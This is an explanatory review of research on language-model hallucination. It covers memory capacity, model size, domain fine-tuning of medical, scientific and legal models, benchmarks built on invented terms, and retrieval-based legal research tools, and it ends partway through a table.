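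As a rough estimate, the hospital's 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) puts an entire synthetic biography, apart from the person's name, at about 47.6 bits, so 50 bits is a generous allowance for one fact. If the hospital stocks 500 medicines and needs 200 facts about each, those 100,000 facts would take up 5 million bits, less than 0.04% of the model's capacity.

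The real capacity for such facts is probably much smaller. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory available for arbitrary facts is orders of magnitude below the number of parameters. Structured knowledge takes up much of the space, and training methods discourage pure memorisation. The last two rows of the table therefore assume that only a small part of the model is free to store such facts.

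| Assumption for a 7-billion-parameter model | Bits available | Facts at 50 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits per parameter | 14 billion | 280 million |
| 1 bit per parameter (facts seen 100 times) | 7 billion | 140 million |
| 0.7 bits per parameter (4-bit storage) | 4.9 billion | 98 million |
| 2 bits per parameter, 1% of the model free | 140 million | 2.8 million |
| 2 bits per parameter, 0.1% of the model free | 14 million | 280,000 |

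Even the last row leaves room for the hospital's 100,000 facts, but not for a whole field with millions of them. Li cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

Companies often fine-tune a model by adding a small set of new parameters, called an adapter, and leaving the original ones unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found a capacity of about 2 bits per adapter parameter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold about 20 million bits, still four times what the hospital needs.

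*The Cost of Compression* (2026) gives a condition under which a model has too little memory for the facts it must learn. Suppose a model has B bits of memory for M unrelated facts, and each question has K equally likely answers. If B/M is less than log₂ K, the model must get some answers wrong, even for facts it has seen. A birthday has 365 possible answers, so the threshold is about 8.5 bits per fact.

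If a model stores 2 bits per parameter, Hron and colleagues' smallest model had room for about 1 bit per fact in the smallest set, so it was bound to make errors. Their largest had room for about 500 bits per fact and still got 5% wrong, so lack of space probably doesn't explain those errors. Random word choice explains some of them, since the error rate fell at temperature zero, and imperfect training may explain others.

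Restricting the training data can still help a small model by giving it fewer facts to store. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites research in which removing some of the training data improved the use of limited memory. Real models store facts in shared parameters, where they can interfere with each other. By contrast, *The Cost of Compression* points out that an ideal learner could ignore the facts it had no room for.

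### What larger models get right

Li tested 93 existing models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions ranging from well known to very obscure. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Newer models did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size. But on GPQA Diamond, a test that relies more on reasoning, models of a given size improved by about 2 points a month. A small model from 2026 may therefore reason as well as a much larger one from 2023 without knowing as many facts.

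Li's method makes the link with size look stronger than it might otherwise, because he sorted the questions by difficulty using six models of increasing size and dropped any that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. But SimpleQA, whose questions he didn't select this way, showed a similar link with size across ten models and almost no improvement over time.

How often the training data repeats a fact also matters. Among entities with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding or opening year only 47%. Li's explanation is that thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. Likewise, a drug's name may appear throughout a medical training set while its dose for frail patients appears once.

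Li counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so his accuracy figures don't show how often models hallucinate. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) comes closer to showing this by measuring how often models wrongly commit to an answer instead of abstaining. It compares a smaller and a larger model from each of five families.

| Family | Smaller model | Rate | Larger model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
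| Llama | 3 billion | 34% | 8 billion | 22% |
| Qwen | 4 billion | 38% | 9 billion | 13% |
| Ministral | 3 billion | 25% | 14 billion | 38% |
| Phi-4 | mini | 35% | 14 billion | 20% |
| Gemma | 4 billion | 43% | 12 billion | 28% |

The larger model did better in four families and worse in Ministral. So size usually helps, but other differences between models can outweigh it.

Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) found in *DAHL*, an earlier biomedical test, that the benefit of larger models levelled off. They split long answers into individual claims and checked each one. The average share of correct claims rose from 76% for a Qwen-2 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 89% at 7 billion, but only to 90% at 72 billion. Li found no levelling off at that size, perhaps because his questions demand a particular fact. A model writing a long answer can fill much of it with common facts that a smaller model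 also has.

Size also helps more with some kinds of error than others. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested coding models with requests that no program could fulfil. A textbook example is predicting whether any given program will ever stop. The hallucination rate on these requests fell from 84% in the smallest group of models to 32% in the largest. Other requests mentioned software packages that sounded real but didn't exist. The smaller and larger versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss model had almost the same rates on these, 79% and 80%. A model can work out that a task is impossible, but a plausible package name gives no clue that the package doesn't exist. However, one very large model, MiniMax-M3, had a rate of only 31% on the invented packages.

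### Facts that a model has stored but can't produce

A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has learned the fact. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (ICML 2026), Ricco, Onofri and colleagues asked ten base models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters about recurring events in 2020 and 2022. Each model answered every question 150 times, often giving both right and wrong answers to the same question. Ricco and colleagues conclude that the model had the fact but retrieved it unreliably.

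Some of the right answers could have been luck. A model choosing at random among twenty plausible winners of a competition would be right seven or eight times in 150. Ricco and colleagues removed very lopsided sets of answers, which makes luck a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. They also analysed only questions that a model had answered correctly several times, so their results don't show what share of all hallucinations comes from unreliable retrieval.

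Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and retrieval separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question. To test retrieval, they removed the passage and asked about the fact in four ways. Two of the questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played its first gig.

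Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including four versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. They found that larger models had stored more of the facts but weren't necessarily better at retrieving them. Even the strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't reliably answer questions about 25–33% of them without working through the question first. The standard was strict, since a model had to get all four versions of the question right more than half the time.

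So putting the right facts into a specialised model's training data isn't enough. A model might complete a sentence from the formulary perfectly but give the wrong answer when a nurse words the question differently. Letting a model reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts it had stored but couldn't produce directly.

### Can a small model know its limits?

OpenAI argues that small models can avoid hallucination too. If someone asks a question in Māori, a small model with no knowledge of the language can respond "I don't know", while a model with some knowledge has to determine whether it has enough to answer. OpenAI adds that good calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. For example, a model that gives every possible birthday a probability of 1 in 365 is perfectly calibrated, even though it has no information about anyone's birthday.

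The argument works best when there is an obvious boundary to what a model has learned, such as a language. A small medical model is more like the model that has learned some Māori. It has learned a lot about common drugs and less about rare ones, and the wording of a question may not indicate whether a drug is common or rare.

Some evidence suggests that small models can judge their own answers. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested five model configurations on three sets of questions. Larger models were more accurate, but their confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But *Second Guess* (2026) cites research in which smaller models were more overconfident. Both findings could be true, because a model that is always too confident may still be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

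How often a model declines to answer can also matter more than its size. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion both answered 38.8% of questions acceptably, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of all questions and Gemma on 59%. Llama declined to answer most of the rest, while Gemma declined fewer than 3% of all questions.

Developers can train a model to decline to answer, but the training examples have to match what the model knows. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on trivia questions. They had the model answer the questions, kept its correct answers as training examples, and replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know". They then trained a second copy of the small model in the same way, but used answers from the 13-billion-parameter version.

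The second copy gave an average of 125% more wrong answers on new questions across five lengths of training. Wee and Baghdadi argue that it had learned to guess, because the larger model could correctly answer questions that the smaller one couldn't, and the training rewarded the smaller one for answering them anyway.

Out of 17,524 test questions, the second copy gave on average about 787 more wrong answers and 787 more right ones. Errors rose from 9% to 16% of attempted answers. Whether the second copy is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

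The experiment doesn't fully establish the cause. The larger model's examples included fewer cases of "I don't know", so the small model may simply have learned to decline less often, whichever questions the examples covered. Wee and Baghdadi also tested only one pair of models. Still, the result suggests that companies that use a large model to write training examples for a small one may teach the small model to answer when it should decline, if they don't check which answers it already knows.

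## Does training a model on one field make it more reliable in that field?

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical text expects it to make fewer fabricated claims about medicine. Wee and Baghdadi's experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because the training examples changed how readily their small model guessed as well as the facts it had learned.

The fairest test compares a specialised model with the general model it came from, since the two share a size, a design and most of their training. If an old medical model does worse than a new general one from another company, the cause could be the medical training or the model's age or size. Two papers from 2026 compare specialised models with their original general models. One tested them on writing about real scientific topics, and the other on questions about things that don't exist.

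### Seven scientific models and their parents

Abu Ahmad and colleagues collected 500 topics from each of five fields, from engineering to the humanities. Most topics came from survey articles with more than 100 citations, and the humanities topics came from an online encyclopaedia of philosophy. They asked 18 models to write a paragraph on each of the 2,500 topics from memory and then list references supporting it. Seven of the models were scientific versions of general models in the same test.

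Software split the paragraphs into claims and compared each claim with the full text of the survey article. Other software looked up each reference in CrossRef, a register of academic publications. In the table, the claim score is the share of claims that the article supports, with a deduction for short paragraphs. Higher is better for both scores.

| General model | Scientific version | Claim score | Citation score |
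|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | SciTulu 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 |
| Tulu 2 70B | SciTulu 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SciLitLLM 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | SciLitLLM 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 |
| Qwen3 8B | S1-Base 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 |
| Qwen3 32B | S1-Base 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 |

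Scientific training made almost no difference to the claim score in the two Tulu pairs and lowered it by 2 to 7 points in the other five. For three of the pairs, Abu Ahmad and colleagues also checked claims against Google search results. There, SciLitLLM 7B again scored worse than its parent, SciTulu 70B scored about the same, and OpenScholar scored slightly better. They attribute OpenScholar's gain to its design, which uses retrieved documents.

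The citation score fell in all seven pairs. It combines the percentage of listed references that exist with a measure of how many real references the model supplied, up to a target of five. A model that lists only one reference, which is real, therefore scores 0.33, less than the 0.40 for a model that lists five references, two of them real. Tulu 2 70B listed about five references per topic and SciTulu 70B about two, so part of the fall from 0.300 to 0.177 probably comes from listing fewer. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 pair is easier to interpret because both versions listed between five and six, and the score still fell from 0.323 to 0.278.

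Abu Ahmad and colleagues also found that scientific models sound slightly more certain than general ones but have slightly lower internal certainty, measured by the probability a model gave each token it wrote. On a scale from 1 to 6 for how certain each sentence sounded, the median was 4.87 for scientific models and 4.84 for general ones. The median probabilities work out at about 86% per token for scientific models and 88% for general ones.

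The differences in wording and internal confidence are small and don't hold in every pair of models. SciTulu 7B and S1-Base 8B clearly combined firmer wording with lower internal confidence. Three of the other scientific models had higher internal confidence than their parent models, and both sizes of SciLitLLM used slightly less certain wording. A buyer can't assume that a specialised model will use firmer wording than a general one.

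The claim scores also depend on software whose verdicts often differ from people's. Abu Ahmad and colleagues had graduates in each field judge a sample of 958 claims. The checker that used survey articles matched their judgments 61% of the time, and the one that used Google matched 69%. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.05 for the first checker and 0.27 for the second. The second figure may be too high, since the graduates relied mainly on that checker's own search results. Kappa between the graduates themselves was only 0.30.

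The drops in the claim score are therefore weak evidence on their own. Random mistakes by the checker would tend to hide a difference between models rather than create one, but the checker might also make more mistakes on one model's writing style than on another's. The reference check is much more reliable, since it agreed with a person on 90% of 115 references. However, it only shows that a publication exists, and 10 of the 35 real references in that sample had nothing to do with the topic.

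### Asking about things that don't exist

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) ask models about terms and names for which there are no facts, so they don't have to decide which claims are true.

To make invented terms, the researchers started with lists of real ones from medicine, science and law. Software cut words in two and joined the parts, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words in a real term, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For the names of events, places and creative works, it added rarer words to a common pattern. For example, "Methods in", which appears in many conference titles, became "Methods in Intelligent Human". The software then searched for each result in more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books and academic papers and discarded any it found, leaving 62,411 terms and names.

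Entermolecule chemistry does not exist, so a model that explains what it is or says when it began must have invented the answer. The hallucination rate here is the share of all questions that a model answers without abstaining. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifies the responses and counts as abstentions those that express doubt, suggest that the user misspelled something, or offer a meaning as a guess.

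The method can count plausible answers as hallucinations. The list includes "levamisole dermatitis", which a doctor who had never seen the phrase could reasonably take to mean a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. A model that gives this meaning without a caveat counts as hallucinating, just like one that invents a date of discovery. Some terms on the list may exist outside the collection that Jung and Gonen searched. The rate also misses some errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions themselves and found that 11 contained false information about something related.

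Three specialised models were tested on invented terms from their own fields. The rates are averages over questions about whether a term exists, what it means, and when and where it originated.

| Field | General model | Hallucination rate | Specialised model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B | 90% | MedGemma 4B | 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B | 67% | BioMistral 7B | 76% |
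| Law | Mistral 7B | 64% | SaulLM 7B | 90% |

Compared with the models they were built from, MedGemma invented answers about half as often, while BioMistral and SaulLM did so more often. SaulLM, a legal model, answered nine in ten questions about legal terms that don't exist, such as "reversion nullius".

The choice of general model affected the hallucination rate more than specialised training did. Across the full collection, the rate was 7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 73% for Gemma 3 12B. But a low rate is less useful if a model declines indiscriminately, and the models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

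Jung and Gonen found that models hallucinated more often when a question presumed that a term was real. Their six main models hallucinated on 16% of questions that asked whether something exists and 33% of questions that asked what it means. The gap was much wider for GPT-OSS 20B, a model that reasons before answering. At its lowest reasoning setting, it accepted an invented term 4% of the time when asked directly whether the term existed, but explained its meaning 55% of the time and gave it a place of origin 73% of the time.

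People at work mostly ask questions that assume the thing they're asking about exists. A nurse who misreads a drug's name on a chart will ask for the dose, not whether the drug exists.

Larger models didn't always hallucinate less. Averaged over all the question types for terms and names, the hallucination rate in the Qwen 3 family fell from 21% at 1.7 billion parameters to 7% at 14 billion, then rose to 18% at 32 billion. Llama 3's rate rose from 8% at 8 billion parameters to 22% at 70 billion. A model can't have learned facts about an invented term, so the result depends on whether it declines to answer.

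Few users will ask about invented terms such as "entermolecule chemistry", but many will ask about rare diseases and obscure statutes. Jung and Gonen therefore compared how often models abstained from answering questions about invented terms and about rare real ones. Abstention rates on invented terms correlated strongly with those on rare terms (0.76, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but much more weakly with those on common terms (0.32). A model that readily explains invented diseases is probably also unreliable on diseases that its training text rarely mentions.

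### Medical models against unrelated general models

Other medical comparisons also favour general models, but they don't pair each specialised model with the general model it was built from. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones. The median share of responses free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical models.

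The paper's medical models include Meditron and Med-Alpaca, both from 2023, while its general models include newer commercial systems such as o3-mini. So a newer general model might beat an older medical one even if medical training helped.

The paper's statistics are also inconsistent. Seven general and four medical models make 28 possible pairs, and the reported test statistic of 27 means that the general model did better in 27 of them. The reported p-value of 0.012 fits this, since a result at least this lopsided would occur about 1.2% of the time if the two groups were no different. But the reported effect size is 0.64. This measure is the share of pairs the general models won minus the share they lost, so 27 wins would give 0.93. An effect of 0.64 would mean about 23 wins and a p-value near 0.11, which is weak evidence of any difference. The 0.64 is probably the mistake, since the other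 two figures are consistent.

Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, tested models that answer questions about images. They used 1,000 questions about scans, X-rays, heart tracings and tissue samples. A quarter were ordinary, and the rest contained a trap, such as a false assumption about the patient or an image of the wrong kind. They measured accuracy, the share of all questions a model got right, so misreading a scan lowers the score as much as inventing a finding does.

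In comparisons between models of the same size, the medical models got fewer questions right than the general ones. LLaVA-Med, with 7 billion parameters, got 7.5% right, while the general model LLaVA-1.5 got 40.3%. MedGemma 4B got 27.0% right, while the general model Qwen3-VL 4B got 64.2%. The medical models also did worse on the ordinary questions, so the trick questions don't account for the whole gap. LLaVA-Med got none of the 250 questions based on false assumptions right, which may mean that it couldn't handle the format.

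MedGemma is built on Gemma, not Qwen, so its deficit may have nothing to do with medical training. In Jung and Gonen's full test, Gemma 3 12B hallucinated on 73% of questions and Qwen 3 8B on about 10%. That test used text questions and different versions of the models, but it shows how far apart the two families can be before medical training. Within MedGemma, size also made a large difference on questions with a false assumption. The 4-billion-parameter version got 2% right and the 27-billion-parameter version 70%.

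Hospitals usually choose between finished products. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, a study in *Nature Medicine* compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and the general models did better on several medical tests. heise online's *Medicine*, which appears to cover the same study, reports that the researchers suspect larger training sets and faster development may matter more than medical specialisation. The doctors who assessed the answers found no statistically significant difference in safety.

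This comparison can help a hospital decide what to buy, but it can't isolate the effect of specialised training, because the products differ in many other ways. If the researchers are right about the pace of development, a specialised model is also at a disadvantage because its developers start from whichever general model is available at the time, and newer general models may overtake it before its replacement is ready.

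### Can fine-tuning teach a model new names?

A company may want to teach a model about its own products, which no public model was trained on. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal et al., 2026) simulated this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on documentation for a software library called Lamini. The material was 1,260 questions with answers, including 140 for testing.

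After training, the model answered about 82% of the test questions correctly, although nearly half of those answers contained extra details. The test questions closely resembled the training questions, so the model could do well by repeating what it had seen.

Porwal and colleagues then chose 39 names of functions and settings in the library. They judged that someone could guess the purpose of 23 from the name alone, as with "cancel_job". The other 16 had less helpful names, such as "test_cache". The model had to describe what each one did, then supply the name when given the description, and then pick the name out of a list of similar ones. A name went on to the next test only if the model had passed the previous test for that name.

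| Kind of name | Names tested | Described correctly | Supplied from a description | Picked from similar names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clear from the name | 23 | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| Purpose unclear from the name | 16 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Porwal and colleagues report 0% retrieval for the unclear names, but that figure is based on only the three names that reached the second stage. The first stage is stronger evidence. The model could describe 20 of the 23 guessable names but only 3 of the 16 unclear ones, which suggests that it often worked out the meaning from the name instead of remembering it. In the third stage, where it had to choose among plausible alternatives, the model failed on eight of the nine guessable names that remained.

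Lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the failure. Porwal and colleagues trained roughly 80 million parameters, about 1.16% of the model's total, which should be ample for a small software library at the 2 bits per parameter measured for adapters. More repetition might have helped, since the model made only four passes over the material and Hron and colleagues' models needed 20 or more. The experiment shows that the training taught the model little about these names, but it doesn't show that the training made the model hallucinate more, because Porwal and colleagues didn't report how it performed before fine-tuning.

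### How more training could lead to more invention

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its model on questions and answers about drugs the model has never encountered. When asked for the dose of one of them, the model at first gives some probability to "I'm not sure" and spreads the rest over a dozen numbers. The answer in the training example is 40 mg, so training adjusts the parameters to make "40 mg" more likely.

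Training a model on an example that gives a drug's dose as 40 mg can strengthen the connection between that drug and 40 mg, or it can make the model more likely to give some number for any unfamiliar drug. Every example in the training set reinforces the habit of giving a number, while only a few cover any particular drug, so the model may learn to answer confidently well before it learns the doses. It then gives a number even when a nurse asks about a drug that wasn't in the training set.

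According to Abu Ahmad and colleagues, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on new knowledge increases hallucination, and Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning does little to help models acquire new knowledge. A later, much smaller experiment by Porwal and colleagues supports only the second finding. Wee and Baghdadi's experiment fits the first, because their model guessed more after training on answers it didn't already know.

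Among the scientific models, SciLitLLM and S1-Base had the largest drops in claim score. Both were trained on large amounts of scientific text before being fine-tuned on instructions. SciTulu's scientific training used only instruction examples, and its claim score barely changed. This is what one would expect if learning many new facts causes the drops. But all the models given the extra training on scientific text came from the Qwen family, so the difference may lie in the parent model.

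Further training can also make a model lose the habit of declining questions. Developers often train general assistants to decline some questions, but further training changes the same parameters, and nothing preserves the habit if the new examples never include "I don't know". The results for BioMistral and SaulLM are consistent with this. The scientific paragraphs can't show whether this happened, because hardly any model declined to write one. Some scientific models declined to give references more often than their parent models did, although that count includes responses in which the software found no references.

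Training a model on one field can also erase facts it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model trained on thousands of cardiology papers may lose some information about kidneys, which it may need to answer a question about a heart drug's side effects.

A model can learn a field's phrasing without learning its facts, because stock phrases recur far more often than any one finding. Porwal and colleagues' model used an average of 2.4 specialist terms per answer, compared with 1.6 in the reference answers, and its answers were almost twice as long. When they asked whether Lamini could process audio and video, the model answered yes and explained how, using the library's vocabulary. The reference answer was that video might need additional tools.

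None of these experiments separates one cause from another. Doing so would take several copies of the same general model, each fine-tuned with one thing changed, such as whether the facts are new or whether the examples include "I don't know". Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their models differ in training method, source text and data mixture.

### Why did MedGemma improve?

Jung and Gonen don't explain why MedGemma improved. Gemma 3 4B may have had unusual room to improve, since it answered 90% of the questions about invented medical terms, compared with Mistral's initial 67%. Almost any further training that made Gemma more cautious would have lowered its rate. MedGemma still invented an answer to nearly half the questions.

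MedGemma's lower hallucination rate may also come from declining to answer more often. Jung and Gonen checked whether their main models declined to explain common real terms as well as invented ones, but they didn't run this check on the specialised models. If MedGemma also declines to explain real diseases such as pneumonia, its lower rate is a poor reason to choose it. If it declines only the invented ones, its developers have found a way to specialise a model without the damage seen in BioMistral.

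MedGemma 4B is probably not good at spotting false assumptions in general, since it accepted almost all of those in Cao and Peng's image questions. Its improvement on invented terms may depend on the kind of question. Either way, MedGemma shows that medical fine-tuning does not always increase hallucination. The effect depends on the parent model and on what the developers put in the training examples.

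### What about models built from scratch?

All the specialised models in these comparisons began as general models. A supporter of FICO's focused models, which are trained on controlled text from the start, could argue that the results show a problem with fine-tuning rather than specialisation.

A model trained from scratch on medical text has no earlier facts to overwrite and no existing habit of declining to answer that the training could weaken. Its developers can also choose every training document, which keeps some errors out of the data. But the model can still learn the style of medical writing better than the rarer facts. Unless the developers add examples of declining to answer, training also does little to teach the model when to decline.

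The closest evidence comes from Hron and colleagues, who trained models from scratch on only a database. The models still made errors, even about facts in their training data, so controlling the training text doesn't prevent hallucination by itself. This is only a loose comparison with a focused model, because the database covered far more than one field and contained each fact only once. A company could repeat its important facts many times and train the model to decline other questions.

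A bank could test a focused model more directly by using Jung and Gonen's method on its own product names. It would cut up and recombine the names, discard any result that appears in its records, and ask both the focused model and a general model of the same size about the rest. It would also need to ask about real products, because a model that declined every question would score perfectly on the invented ones.

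## How much does it help to make the model answer from supplied documents?

A company can also supply the facts along with each question, without retraining the model. The hospital's assistant works this way when it answers from the formulary instead of from memory. Its accuracy then depends less on whether the model memorised a dose and more on whether a search program finds the right page and the model uses that page correctly.

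### From recalling a fact to reading it

Suppose a nurse asks for the paracetamol limit for a frail patient. Software has already split the formulary into passages, and it searches for those that best match the question. A simple search looks for shared words, such as "paracetamol" and "frail". A more complex one uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the search can match "frail" with "elderly and underweight". The software puts the best few passages into the prompt with the nurse's question, and the model writes its answer from them.

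The passages change the model's predictions. Without them, the model might put most of its probability on the usual limit of 4 grams. When the prompt contains the words "frail patients: maximum 3 grams a day", 3 becomes a much likelier continuation, because documents in the training text often repeat details from a few lines earlier. The model can therefore get a fact right even if the training data mentioned it once or never. The hospital can also change the limit by editing the page, without retraining the model.

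*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford-led study of legal research software, compares answering from supplied documents to answering with the book open. Its example is a question about the year of a court decision. A model working from memory may get the year wrong if the case is obscure. With retrieval, the software looks up the case in a legal database and gives the model the record.

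### Where errors still get in

Sometimes the supplied documents don't contain the answer. A legal question may be too new for any court to have answered it, and a hospital's formulary has nothing about drugs the hospital doesn't stock. The model should then decline to answer, but it can still produce an answer from what it learned in training.

In other cases the right passage exists, but the search returns a different one. Most search programs rank passages by how similar they are to the question. Magesh and colleagues point out that this works poorly in law, where a rule may apply only in one state or one period. An overruled decision can match a question as well as the decision that replaced it. When they asked Lexis+ AI, a product of the legal publisher LexisNexis, about abortion law, it applied a standard from the *Casey* decision, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Outsiders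 can't see how the product works, so they can't tell whether the old standard came from a retrieved document or from the model's memory. If it came from a document, the answer reflected its source accurately but was still wrong about the law.

Even when the prompt contains the right page, the model can misread it. If the page lists 4 grams for most adults and 3 grams for frail patients, the model may take the number from the wrong line. Its training makes some of these mistakes more likely. Magesh and colleagues note that a model may have seen far more text supporting a general rule than an exception, and may follow the rule even when the retrieved passage contains the exception.

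The model can also cite a real source for something the source doesn't support. For example, Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules about the legal effect of missing a deadline, but the rules contain no such paragraph. A reader who clicks on a citation like this finds a real document and has to read it to discover the mistake.

Retrieval doesn't necessarily correct a false assumption in a question either. A user of another Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. The product accepted the assumption and added more false information about the case.

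### What the legal tools achieved in 2024

After courts sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT invented, legal publishers began to advertise retrieval as the remedy. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations to nearly zero. Neither company published evidence for its claim.

Magesh and colleagues cite an earlier study by Dahl and colleagues (2024), in which general models without legal databases hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions on average. Magesh's team wrote more than 200 questions to test three commercial legal products and GPT-4. They registered the questions publicly before the test so that they couldn't later drop inconvenient ones, and they checked the answers by hand.

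An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. It counted as incomplete if it failed to address the question or lacked proper citations. The three legal products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4. The table gives approximate figures derived from this range and the other reported results.

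| Product | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | about 25% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | about 17% | over 60% | over 42% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI across all questions, but only because it gave so few complete answers. Its complete answers were about twice as likely as those from Lexis+ AI to contain a hallucination.

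LexisNexis's promise could be literally true despite these results, because it covers linked citations. If every link opens a real case, the promise holds even when the answer misdescribes the case. Magesh and colleagues complain that vendors often leave "hallucination" undefined, which makes such promises hard to test.

The comparison with GPT-4 suggests that retrieval helped, although the products may have differed from GPT-4 in other ways. We can't estimate the size of the improvement by subtracting 17–33% from Dahl and colleagues' 58–82%, because the two studies used different questions.

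### Do specialised legal products still beat a general chatbot?

These results describe software from 2024. General chatbots have since gained web search, so comparing a legal product with ChatGPT now means comparing a system that searches a legal database with one that searches the open web, rather than one that answers without documents.

*VLAIR*, an October 2025 report by Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, compared ChatGPT with three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Vals AI gave them 200 research questions in July 2025. Six large law firms and other contributors had supplied the questions, along with reference answers. Lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI answered the same questions. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing where it came from.

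The legal products and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy. Of the ten types of question, ChatGPT was more accurate on five, the legal products on four, and they tied on one. The legal products scored 6 points higher for the quality of their sources. ChatGPT had better sources only on questions that needed the most recent information, which a closed database may lack. In the overall score, which combined accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers lost points partly because their shorter answers left out some elements of the model answers.

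Incomplete answers and failures to respond may also have lost points, so an accuracy of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of answers were hallucinations. ChatGPT could not find the necessary documents for eight questions. It typically gave a warning about this and then answered from memory, which earned it partial credit. That may help a lawyer who reads the warning, but it breaks the rule of answering only from documents.

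The test also made searching easier than it is in practice. Vals AI specified which jurisdiction to search, because some legal products have a filter for this. On 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average, although ChatGPT's score did not fall.

The results may make legal products as a group look better than they are, because vendors could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are absent, and the published results include neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters did appear in Vals AI's previous report, in February 2025, but LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI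 Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) says that report covered tasks such as summarising documents and left out legal research. At least one of the tested companies is also a Vals AI customer.

On this evidence, a specialised legal product no longer gives more accurate answers than a general chatbot with web search, at least among the products whose results are public. Restricting the system to a legal database did improve the citations, which makes the answers easier to check.

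### General models with and without search

Vals AI tested ChatGPT only with search, so its results can't show how much search contributed. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with and without search.

Their test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims.

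Software splits the answers into claims, searches for each cited source and reads the full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that are hallucinations. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so their rate is the share of answers that contain a software package, function or setting that doesn't exist.

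Two postgraduate students checked about 120 of the claims by hand. The software agreed with them on 97% of references and on 88% of judgments about whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of those judgments.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking without search | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 without search | With search |
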